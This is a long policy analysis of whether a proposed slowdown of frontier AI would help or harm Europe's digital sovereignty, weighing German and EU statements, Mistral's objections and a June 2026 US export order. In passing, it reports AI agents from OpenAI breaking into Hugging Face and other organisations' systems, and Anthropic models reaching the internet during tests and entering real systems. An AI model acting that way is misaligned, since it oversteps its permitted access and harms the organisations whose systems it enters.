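Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the minister both spoke at the federal government's yearly digital summit in Berlin in early November. Merz, who spoke on 2 November, went further than anyone at the ministry had in September. He called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" and said that Germany must at all costs avoid becoming entirely dependent on third parties. *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that he wants Germany to develop and operate its own technology along the whole supply chain, from hardware to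 software. He admitted that this would take an enormous effort.

A country can avoid complete dependence by keeping a second supplier and enough computers of its own. Making everything from the chip to the finished program is a much larger task, which even the United States doesn't manage alone, since its AI companies rely on chips made in Taiwan. The practical steps Stanciuc lists are closer to the smaller aim of avoiding complete dependence. Germany plans to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030 and to work with like-minded governments such as Canada and France. At an investment summit in October, companies including Amazon and Nvidia joined in pledges worth more than €225 billion. Some of the money for computing in Germany would therefore come from the American companies Merz doesn't want to depend on.

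The Ifo Institute, a large German economic research institute, considers Germany unready to benefit fully from the AI boom because its high-tech sector is small, its digital public services are weak, skilled workers are scarce, and offices still rely on paper.

Merz also said that AI is "Gesellschaftspolitik", a matter of social policy, and that people must be at its centre. The Berlin advocacy group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie was pleasantly surprised by the words but doubted that the government acts on them (*KI als Gesellschaftspolitik*, 2026). It argued that the government's digital policy is mainly industrial policy, that dependence on the big technology companies is growing, and that hardly any civil-society groups or critics were on the programme.

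For Wildberger, the summit was about both speed and trust. He wants Germany to be a "KI-Land", an AI country, by 2030 and to bring people along, according to Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026). Esther Menhard, who covered the summit for the Catholic news agency KNA, heard much less about trust. Her article *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (2026) reports that in his speech on the second day, he assigned people who point to the risks of AI to a "Team Nein" and invited everyone to join his "Team Ja". He also demanded large-scale deregulation and a clear strategy for securing computing power.

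Menhard's article is openly hostile, and she paraphrases the description of who belongs to "Team Nein". If her paraphrase is fair, it is hard to reconcile with the ministry's assurance in September that it took the developers' warnings seriously. Amodei would belong to "Team Nein" by the standard of the summit speech, although he runs one of the companies that Germany wants to catch up with.

The critics Menhard interviewed mostly had different concerns from Amodei's. Kai Dittmann, head of policy at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation, found that questions such as how easily people can reach a public office online and whether it protects their privacy were missing. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, wanted a debate about what Germany should and shouldn't use AI for. Neither complaint is a reason to slow down the frontier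 labs, but both are relevant to Germany's argument, because Germany assumes that more AI development is good for Europe without specifying what the AI is for.

Horstmann's criticism of the word "sovereign" is more fundamental. The summit's motto was secure, sovereign and competitive AI, but according to Menhard, nobody from the government, including Wildberger, explained whether sovereign AI means models developed in Europe or open-source models from anywhere. Horstmann thinks that only open-source models and applications give users full control. Menhard points out that the government's partnership with Canada, the Sovereign Technology Alliance, has so far mainly led to the Canadian company Cohere buying the German start-up Aleph Alpha, and that Cohere's models are not open-source. If Horstmann is right, Europe could gain a good deal of sovereignty by adopting and adapting models that others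 publish, and would have less reason to fear slower development of the most advanced AI. The ministry's worry makes more sense if sovereignty requires European companies that can compete with OpenAI.

Menhard also mentions research by the watchdog LobbyControl into Wildberger's personal links with Sam Altman, and suggests these links help explain why the summit avoided awkward questions about AI. The links can hardly explain the September statement, because Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei two days earlier.

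### What had changed by late November

Wildberger was still making the same case on 19 November in a Euronews interview, *Digitalminister Wildberger* (2026), which ran under the headline that Europe must catch up with the United States and China. He talked about digital sovereignty and expanding Germany's computing infrastructure, as he had in the spring.

Over time, more senior politicians made the argument and claimed higher stakes. In March a minister called AI perhaps the great opportunity for Germany, and by November the chancellor called control over it existential. For its plans to build AI, the government could also point to a computing power target and a long list of investment pledges, with numbers and dates.

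Germany's position on safety had changed mainly in how it described the danger. In March a minister had worried about jobs and homework. By the end of July he was asking for stronger safeguards against autonomous agents, and in September his ministry said that such agents required new policy. Reports of the November speeches describe plans for data centres, partnerships and deregulation, but do not specify the new safeguards or how fast Germany thinks the frontier labs should develop AI.

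## The European Commission's case for proof of safety

On 14 September Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said that the EU supports innovation in AI, but that companies have to prove their services are safe for citizens if they want to operate in the bloc. He neither welcomed nor rejected a slowdown, according to The Jerusalem Post's report of his answer.

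Regnier talked about the terms on which a company may sell the AI it has developed, while the digital ministry in Berlin discussed that day whether AI development should go on.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. An authority that wants to take a chair off the market generally has to show that the chair is dangerous, and if it can't, shops can keep selling it. But EU law requires drug makers to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before anyone may sell it. Regnier's position would treat AI companies more like drug makers.

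Who carries the burden of proof matters a great deal for frontier models, because the evidence about them is often unclear. Even METR, which had confidential data from Anthropic, could interpret much of the evidence in several ways. An authority that had to prove danger from such evidence would probably fail in most cases, and so would a company that had to prove safety.

Regnier's reported answer gives no reasons for putting the burden on companies, but there are obvious ones. A developer knows its own model far better than any official in Brussels, can afford the tests, and earns the money if the product sells. It also has a strong motive to cooperate, because it could otherwise lose access to the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants.

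On this view, a company could release a new model every week as long as it could show that each one was safe, so the Commission doesn't need an opinion about speed. Officials wouldn't have to estimate how close AI is to a critical level of capability, which somebody has to do under Amodei's plan. They also wouldn't have to wait for rival labs, or for the US and China, to agree.

A strict condition would still delay new models in Europe, because tests take time and more capable models usually need more of them. But a company waiting to sell in Europe can keep training its next model and use the current one to help, which is the part of the race that worries Amodei most.

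### What would count as proof

Regnier must have meant something weaker than strict proof, such as good evidence that the risks are low. Nobody can strictly prove that a frontier model is safe, because tests can show that a model does something dangerous but can't rule out dangers they didn't find. If the EU required strict proof, no company could sell a frontier model in Europe, and Regnier had just said that the EU is in favour of innovation.

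It remains open how good the evidence has to be, who judges it, and which harms it must cover. "Safe for citizens" could refer to a chatbot that gives a teenager bad advice or to an agent that attacks a hospital's network. A company can collect decent evidence about bad advice from millions of ordinary conversations, but an attack may happen once and without warning.

It is also unclear when developers would have to prove safety. The Jerusalem Post shortened its headline to "Prove safety before deployment" in a list of related articles, but the word "before" doesn't appear in Regnier's reported answer. Requiring proof before release would amount to a licensing requirement, which the AI Act doesn't impose on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce risks, but they don't need the Commission's approval to release them.

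Regnier was therefore either asking for more than the law requires or summarizing existing duties in one sentence. The second is much more likely, partly because of what the Commission proposed for social media two days later. In its summary of von der Leyen's speech, the Commission promises to "reverse the burden of proof" so that platforms will have to prove they are safe for children. The section on AI contains no such promise, although the speech was an obvious occasion to announce a new rule that AI companies must prove safety before they sell anything.

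### Models that nobody sells

Requiring proof of safety for market access has a more serious gap, because both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down concern what happens inside a lab before there is anything to sell. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the requirement would not have applied to it. An escaped agent could also operate in the EU without market approval.

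Regnier had described a wider duty in April. Anthropic was then talking to the Commission about several models, including cybersecurity models that it did not yet offer in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). Regnier pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of rules that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The code, he said, requires a company to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

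The two remarks are consistent if Europe can use market access to influence the whole company. A developer that wants to sell one model in Europe would then accept duties that also cover models it keeps at home or sells only elsewhere. This position is stronger than the one in the September sentence and answers part of the objection. Whether it covers a research prototype is a harder legal question, and in April Regnier was talking about services that a company might at least offer to somebody.

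The threat of exclusion from the European market also works only on companies that want to sell there and are free to do so. In June, Regnier said that a new generation of highly capable models brought significant benefits, including for cyber-defence, but also serious cybersecurity concerns, as Euronews (2026) reported. He added that contingency measures should not discriminate against partners, and that the Commission was looking at the consequences for European users. He was presumably worried that Europeans might lose access to the models or get worse terms than others. If so, the Commission is in a weaker position to threaten the models' makers with exclusion.

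The June remarks, like those in September, also began with the benefits of AI and followed with a warning. Regnier was probably repeating a position he had held for months, which would explain why he said nothing about pacing. Amodei had proposed it only two days before.

### Von der Leyen sides with the chief executives

Most of von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament in Strasbourg on 16 September was about other subjects, and in much of it she called for faster action. "In today's economy, speed is of the essence," she says of permits, grid connections and financing in the official text, *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026). She wanted Europe to "massively accelerate" projects in its strategic interest.

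She called herself an optimist about AI, provided that people "get it right". "Without addressing these risks, we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities," she said, according to the Commission's summary. Like Regnier on the Monday, she treated safety as something Europe needs in order to benefit from AI. Wildberger made a similar point when he called safety a moat.

She then went further than Regnier and supported a slower pace. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports her remarks from Euronews' live coverage, so the exact wording is uncertain. She said the heads of the most advanced companies had called for a slowdown on "self-recursive models", and that if the people developing the technology thought it was time to slow down, the EU should too. By "self-recursive" she presumably meant recursive self-improvement, Amodei's first reason for slowing down, and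 she may have been endorsing a slowdown only for that kind of work.

This argument relies on the chief executives' testimony. People generally do well to believe manufacturers who say their own product is dangerous, and the chief executives know the technology better than politicians do. Slowing down should also cost them money, so they have little reason to ask for it unless they are worried.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported Amodei, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had taken the opposite view the day before the speech, arguing that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely. In her argument, von der Leyen doesn't explain why she should believe Amodei rather than Zuckerberg. To do that, she would have needed evidence of her own about the danger, such as the Hugging Face incident.

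Whether a slowdown would hurt the leading labs is also disputed. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reported that two days after the speech, Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, and others accused their American rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. If Mistral is right, the chief executives weren't speaking against their own interest, and their word should count for less.

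On the Wednesday, the Commission's president accepted several companies' claims about danger without proof, which is in some tension with Regnier's position on the Monday that companies must prove their claims about safety. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company selling a product has an obvious motive to exaggerate its safety and usually a weaker one to exaggerate its risk. Still, a regulator that asks for evidence of safety should probably ask for some evidence of danger too.

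Von der Leyen was also taking a side in the American debate over whether to slow AI. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026) presents her speech as opposition to Donald Trump, who had shown little sympathy for technology executives' warnings. Soares and Jahangir note that US officials and some executives said a slowdown could give China an advantage.

### What she offered the labs

Her offer was modest. She told Parliament that she would "invite the main frontier labs" to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). On this wording, the Commission's role is to help the industry with its own effort. She did not say how much the labs should slow down or what would happen to one that refused. Stanciuc points out that the Commission already had enforcement powers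 over the same models.

Besides offering a place to meet, the Commission could help the labs by telling them which kinds of safety agreement it would accept and which it would punish. Amodei wants the US government to permit the labs to coordinate, but that permission would not protect them in Europe, where the Commission enforces competition law. It is unclear whether von der Leyen had this in mind, but without such an assurance a cautious company lawyer might object to the coordination she wants to support.

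She also promised safety cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries. The Commission's summary lists the subjects as "model evaluation, verification, early warning and more". Verification would be the most useful of these for pacing, since a lab is unlikely to keep to a slower pace if it can't check that its competitors are doing the same.

The summary says that the Commission will "continue" this work, so the promise was partly to carry on existing work. Canada's prominence may also be partly due to the occasion. Von der Leyen greeted its prime minister, Mark Carney, among others at the start of the speech. She went on to propose that Canada become the EU's first associate member, under an arrangement that would include a technology alliance. Britain is home to one of the leading frontier labs, Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American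 parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, so for them Canada and Britain can mainly help with testing.

### An addition to Monday's answer

The table sets the two Commission statements beside the answer of the German digital ministry.

| Question | Regnier, 14 September | Von der Leyen, 16 September | German digital ministry, 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Europe develop AI? | Yes, the EU favours innovation | Yes, above all for use in industry | Yes, digital sovereignty depends on it |
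| Should the frontier labs slow down? | No view reported | Yes, because their own chief executives say so | A halt is not viable for Europe; no clear view on a slower pace |
| Who has to act? | Each company, by proving that its services are safe | The labs, with the Commission's support | Governments, including those of the United States and China |
| What happens to a company that does nothing? | It can't operate in the EU | No penalty mentioned | No penalty mentioned |
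| Which partners are needed? | None mentioned | Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries | The United States and China |

Von der Leyen's speech added to Regnier's answer without withdrawing any of it. He had left the question of speed open. Pacing applies to work inside the labs, while proof of safety applies to what they sell. A company could therefore slow down and still have to prove that its services are safe, or prove this and continue at full speed.

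The change is larger when compared with her own earlier speeches. In 2025 she had described European AI as essential to Europe's future independence. Now she said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself to "draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift. They may overstate it a little, because European AI can be essential without being the most advanced in the world. But the new position makes pacing much easier to support. If Europe can get most of the value by using models that others have built, slowing frontier development mainly means that Europe waits longer for better models.

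Von der Leyen had already made part of this argument three weeks earlier, in a speech to French employers. In the official text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* (2026), she warns that the rules of the game have changed for Europe's economy. She called AI "an economic and technological battle" and said that Europe needed to scale up, according to The National (2026). Just before that, she had said that European businesses were adopting AI about as fast as their American competitors, and she wanted Europe to turn its industry, researchers and data into an advantage. Most of this concerns the use of AI, although the call to scale up sounds like the opposite of a call to slow down. The initiatives she promised in September, for health, transport, food, manufacturing, defence and space, continue the same policy.

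Like von der Leyen, the ministry in Berlin wants European industry to use more AI. They disagree mainly over how much Europe has to build for itself. The ministry rules out a halt because it believes sovereignty requires further development. Von der Leyen thinks that Europe can benefit from frontier AI developed elsewhere, and that it can therefore accept a slowdown at the frontier.

In the opening of the same speech, she said that "the fate of Europe must remain in the hands of Europeans". That is hard to reconcile with leaving the most advanced AI to companies abroad, unless Europe can count on access to their models. Regnier's remarks in June suggest that the Commission wasn't sure it could.

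### The meeting with the labs

Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. Soares and Jahangir describe the guests as leading American labs, whereas the Commission's summary refers only to "the main frontier labs". Mistral, Europe's leading developer, will have no say in a discussion about the pace of its own industry if the Commission invites only Americans. If Mistral is invited, at least one guest will oppose the meeting's purpose.

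It is unclear whether the meeting had taken place by early December or whether anything came of it. The Commission had set no date and may have held it in private. Doubts about the pledge appeared as early as the day after the speech, when Euronews published *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

In a separate event, EU leaders met in Dublin in mid-November for the bloc's first AI summit. They discussed how to strengthen Europe's AI industry while dealing with the risks, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). The plan for AI gigafactories had stalled by then, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026). The leaders were briefed by, among others, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, which had rejected Amodei's call, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has warned for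 years that AI could escape human control. But briefing heads of government does not replace talks among the labs that would have to slow down.

The Commission's work as a regulator had meanwhile moved ahead. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October, less than a month after von der Leyen had offered the labs her support. The prospect of enforcement may make a frank discussion harder to arrange, because a lab that expects questions from the Commission's enforcers has good reason to be careful about what it tells its president.

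## Would a slowdown help or harm Europe's digital sovereignty?

Whether slowing frontier AI development would harm Europe depends partly on how much AI Europe has to build for itself and partly on which companies would have to slow down. Berlin and von der Leyen disagree about how much Europe has to build.

A slowdown could harm Europe's digital sovereignty by keeping its AI developers behind. European developers that are behind can catch up only by improving faster than the leaders for a while, which they can't do if they have to slow down at the same time. Lawmakers would also be writing the rules while a few American companies dominate the field, and would probably take those companies' practices as the standard for newcomers.

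### Mistral and the other objectors

Mistral, the French company with the best chance of building a European frontier model, answered Amodei on 15 September, the day before von der Leyen's speech, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). It accused some established companies of using the moment "to consolidate their market position" and of pushing for regulation that would favour them over competitors. It added that the risks had been clear for months.

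Loeve and colleagues collected similar reactions that week. Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy-software company Proton, called the American position "totally self-serving" and said the companies wanted to keep others dependent on their services. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could "clearly see their self-interest" in making everyone behind them slow down. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, thought the debate was irrelevant for European firms because they first have to catch up.

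Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German start-up Black Forest Labs, said that arbitrary thresholds separating big labs from new entrants would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He objected to a handful of companies deciding what counts as dangerous, choosing the inspectors and asking for an exemption from competition law.

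Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote that it was time to accelerate, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems. That gave him more reason than most to want a slowdown. But he endorsed embedded evaluators, so he evidently thinks a company can accept inspection without slowing down.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, was harsher two weeks later. He told CNBC on 29 September that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Mistral has no plans to slow down. Mensch said companies need systems that can contain agents, and that Mistral gives its customers monitoring for theirs.

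Americans have made the same charge. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic.

Most of these critics have interests of their own. Mistral would benefit from lighter rules, Proton sells an alternative to American software, and Hugging Face depends on developers sharing models freely. That doesn't make them wrong, just as Anthropic's lead doesn't make Amodei wrong, because a proposal can be good or bad for Europe whatever the motives behind it.

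Still, some of Amodei's own statements support his critics. In the September essay he writes that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was presumably reassuring Americans who worry about China, but a European competitor can read the same words as a promise that Europe won't catch up. In the November sequel, he adds that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example on safety works better when the company is in the lead. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been talking about a potential $30 trillion market.

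Amodei's statement is probably too optimistic. If only the leaders slow down, the companies behind them gain ground. The leaders could keep their full advantage only if the followers slowed down too or couldn't make use of the time.

### How safety rules could protect the leaders

Safety rules can help a market leader even if nobody intends it. Testing a model, hosting evaluators and hiring lawyers take up a much smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a small one's. Answering questions from METR's six evaluators would be little work for Anthropic but a noticeable burden for a start-up with a few dozen engineers.

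Some legislators have exempted smaller companies from their strictest AI rules. California's law on frontier AI covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, but its strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. New York amended its law in March 2026 to follow California's language. A young European company could build a very capable model under such a law without facing the strictest rules.

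This answers much of Mistral's complaint and less of Brooks's. Wherever legislators draw the line, a growing company has some reason to stay below it, and a European challenger is likely to be just below the frontier. But without a line, either every developer would have the same duties, which would be worse for start-ups, or nobody would have any, which would leave the July incident without a legal response.

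Kersting's objection doesn't depend on size. A law would mostly resolve it if parliament defined the danger and a public authority chose the inspectors. The objection, like Karpf's similar charge, applies less to the federal law Amodei proposed in November.

### Europe's models, computers and money

By most accounts, including Jarzombek's, Europe has almost none of the world's frontier models. On 3 December, Kostanic (2026) reported in *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* that Europe had 35 national language models. Piotr Sankowski, whom she interviewed, thinks dividing the work into national projects is holding the continent back.

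Sankowski is one of 59 founders and scientists behind The54's open letter of 15 October, *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026). They write that Europe competes with a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power, and that the gap widens every quarter. The EU is negotiating its 2028 to 2034 budget, and they warn that anything left out of the budget will not exist before 2035.

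Mensch thinks the gap is smaller. He calls the American labs' lead "not extremely large" and expects Mistral's next model to narrow it very significantly. He was raising money when he said this, and people will be able to check his prediction once the model is out.

Europe's main plans for computing power are recent. At the end of July the Commission launched a €30 billion programme for seven AI computing centres, according to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Politico report. The centres are presumably the gigafactories that had stalled by mid-November. A group of European companies led by Italy's Domyn is training a frontier model, which is to be open to all of Europe and work in every official EU language. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year.

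A sixfold increase in computers doesn't make research six times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power lets a lab do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship held for Mistral, a sixfold increase would make its research about two and a half times as fast. Mistral's rivals are also buying computers, so the speedup would help it less than if they stood still.

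Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, writes about the American lead over China, which he puts at only a few months in research but about nine to one in computing power. He concludes that the United States can safely slow its research because computing power matters more. If he is right, a slowdown could let European developers close the research gap but still leave them without enough computers to run their models for millions of customers.

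The sums are also very unequal. In September investors valued Mistral at €21 billion. Mensch wrote on 15 October that Europe pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). At that rate, the Commission's €30 billion for computing centres equals about six weeks of payments.

Mensch used the figure to argue that Europe must keep building frontier models. He wrote that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. He said Europe would get "leftovers" and a large trade deficit if it built only applications on foreign models. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agreed. He pointed out that software companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and without European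 models that money goes to the United States.

Max Junestrand, who heads Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI to lawyers, sides with von der Leyen. He thinks it is very unrealistic to start a competitive frontier lab in Europe now and would rather spend the money on using the technology. But even if Mensch is right that Europe has to catch up, a slowdown that bound only American labs would make that easier, so his case for building European models is not an argument against such a slowdown.

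### The loss of access in June 2026

Mensch's warning about closed models had a recent precedent. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic had launched them three days earlier, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its export-control powers, which let it restrict what foreigners may obtain from American companies. The law firm Greenberg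 Traurig describes this as the first known use of its kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the government had not demanded this. Anthropic said this was the way to ensure it complied. Online companies seldom know their customers' citizenship, so Anthropic could hardly have sorted its customers by nationality overnight. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

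The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards. It had watched a demonstration of the method that turned up a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and it considered the order disproportionate.

Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports that the Commission responded on the Sunday, evidently with Regnier's remarks that month about partners. On the Monday, Henna Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and called for measures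 to reduce its dependence on foreign technology to be adopted quickly.

Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Moon (2026) in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic had worked with American regulators on its safeguards and added a classifier that screens requests and blocks attempts to exploit software, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. It then restored the models gradually. These accounts attribute the return to talks between Anthropic and Washington, and mention no European role in them.

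The cut-off is strong evidence that Europe depends on decisions it can't influence. It did limited damage because it was short and affected two models that most customers had used for three days at most. A longer cut-off that also covered the older models would be far more serious.

The episode is less relevant to the pace of AI development. Europeans lost the models because an American department could forbid them, and it could have done so at any pace. Such a loss hurts less when European models are nearly as good as American ones, because companies can switch more easily. A slowdown that binds only the leading AI developers would therefore make Europe safer from another such order if it narrowed the gap, as would anything else that did so.

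Europeans also have a reason to be wary of the American pacing law that Amodei wants. It would probably give the US government more occasions to decide which models a company may release, and in June the government made such a decision without asking anyone in Europe.

By coincidence, several AI experts had published *Europe 2031* the day before the order. In their scenario, Europe becomes irrelevant because it invests too little in AI. The cut-off probably helped make it one of the most discussed papers of the year, according to *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* by Jo Caudron, a writer on technology and geopolitics. Caudron reaches the opposite conclusion to *Europe 2031* and wants Europe to leave the race for the most powerful models and concentrate on the most useful ones. But Europeans can lose access to any American model they depend on, however powerful it is, so his strategy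 works best if Europe can run the useful models itself.

### What Europe could gain

Some executives in Europe supported Amodei. According to *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'* (Forsdick, 2026), Pip White told a forum in London in September that slowing the pace of AI was "important" and would need enforcement across countries. Samer Abu-Ltaif called regulation a prerequisite for responsible innovation and wanted global coordination so that companies don't face different standards in different places.

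The article presents White and Abu-Ltaif as European technology leaders, but both work for American companies. White runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland, northern Europe and Israel, and Abu-Ltaif is Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In the quoted remarks, Abu-Ltaif supports regulation but doesn't call for a slowdown. Daniel Hulme, chief AI officer of the British advertising group WPP, said he didn't expect a slowdown because nobody would agree to one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a London lab with an American parent company, also supports Amodei.

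European AI developers show little sign of wanting a slowdown. The better arguments for one are that Europe is behind in AI and could be harmed by AI accidents.

During a slowdown at the frontier, followers can continue their own research. They can also learn from the leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff or training a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Some of this remains possible during a slowdown.

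AI accidents also cross borders. Besides the German wiki, OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Australian portal for health statistics, and by late October OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour, as Parrack recounts. Anthropic has described three cases in which its models reached the internet during a test and entered an organisation's real systems. If digital sovereignty includes keeping intruders out of European computers, slower and more careful AI development in California helps it.

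But the argument from accidents would also apply to Mistral once its models reached the frontier, so exempting followers makes sense only while they are behind.

### A developer twelve months behind

A simple example shows how much depends on who has to slow down. Suppose that a European developer is 12 months behind the leading lab and that both improve at the same speed. Call the progress either makes in a month one step, so the European developer is 12 steps behind. A slowdown lasts 24 months and halves the speed of every company it binds. The gap at the end, in steps, is then

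gap = 12 + 24 × (leader's speed − European developer's speed),

where 1 is today's speed and 0.5 is half of it. The table counts steps from the leader's present level.

| Case | Leader after 24 months | European developer after 24 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the leader slows down | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Everyone slows down | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Only the European developer slows down | 24 | 0 | 24 |

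If the slowdown applies only to the leader, the European developer catches up exactly when the slowdown ends. If it applies to everyone, the gap stays at 12 steps, but the European developer, at half speed, needs the full 24 months to reach the leader's present level. Its customers therefore wait twice as long for that level as they would without a slowdown. Europe would fare worst if it slowed down alone, which Amodei has not proposed.

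This result depends on how much of the European developer's progress comes from imitating the leader. Suppose half of it comes from imitation, and that half slows when the leader slows. The developer's speed then falls to 0.75, even though no rule binds it, and the gap shrinks only to 6 steps.

A law might also bind any developer whose model passes a certain level. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing roughly this way, as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build models above a specified capability level. If legislators set the level at today's frontier and also applied it in Europe, the European developer would work at full speed for 12 months, reach the level and then slow down too. The gap would again shrink to 6 steps and stay there until the rule ended, so a follower could come much closer but couldn't overtake.

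The formula also covers Mistral's fear. If everyone has to slow down and the paperwork is harder for small companies, the leader might run at 0.5 and the European developer at 0.4, and the gap would grow to a little over 14 steps. That is a real loss, but smaller than the word "entrench" might suggest.

Having no slowdown may be worse for Europe than this comparison assumes. If AI is speeding up the labs' own research, as Amodei believes, the labs with the best models benefit most. If the leader advanced 1.5 steps a month while the European developer stayed at 1, the gap would double from 12 steps to 24 in two years. A slowdown that bound everyone and kept the gap at 12 would then be better for the European developer than no slowdown, even though its own models would have to improve more slowly.

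Europe therefore has most to gain from a slowdown that binds the leading developers and exempts those behind or delays their duties, and most to lose from rules that slow European developers more than American ones. The ministry's claim that sovereignty requires development and Mensch's wish to catch up are both compatible with the first kind of slowdown. But the example measures only the gap between models, and a developer that catches up may still lack the computers and customers to compete.

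### Evidence that would settle it

The effect on Europe's digital sovereignty would depend largely on how a law is worded, especially whether it sets a threshold by capability, computing power or revenue, and whether it applies to foreign models. There is no text yet, so Mistral and Amodei could both be right if they have different laws in mind.

Independent testers can measure how much followers gain from a delay. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and Anthropic has postponed training its next model. Testers could record how long European developers take to match each American model before and after those delays. If the lag shrinks by about as much as the leaders waited, followers are using the time. If European progress slows when the leaders pause, much of it probably depends on imitation. Mistral's sixfold expansion will make the comparison harder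 to interpret, so testers should also follow other models, including Domyn's.

Companies of different sizes could also help measure the burden of compliance by reporting how many staff they assign to safety tests and audits, and how long this work delays a release. If the delay is much longer at small firms, Mistral's charge is well founded.

The best evidence of a European substitute's value would come from the customers who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Researchers could ask them what they used during the 19 days, what switching cost them, and whether they considered a European model good enough.

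## Does EU law already require what Amodei asked for?

On the day Amodei published his essay, Constantin wrote on the technology news site The Next Web that much of what he described had been law in the EU since 2 August 2025. She is right about testing models, reducing risks and reporting incidents, and partly right about outside evaluators. But no EU law limits how fast a company may improve its models, and Amodei mainly wanted a slower pace.

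Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline makes little difference at the frontier, where hardly any model is that old.

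### Which models the strictest rules cover

The AI Act sets fairly light duties for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation, and heavier ones for "general-purpose models with systemic risk". Only the heavier duties resemble Amodei's proposal. The definition printed with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes a systemic risk as one that comes from the high-impact capabilities of such models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

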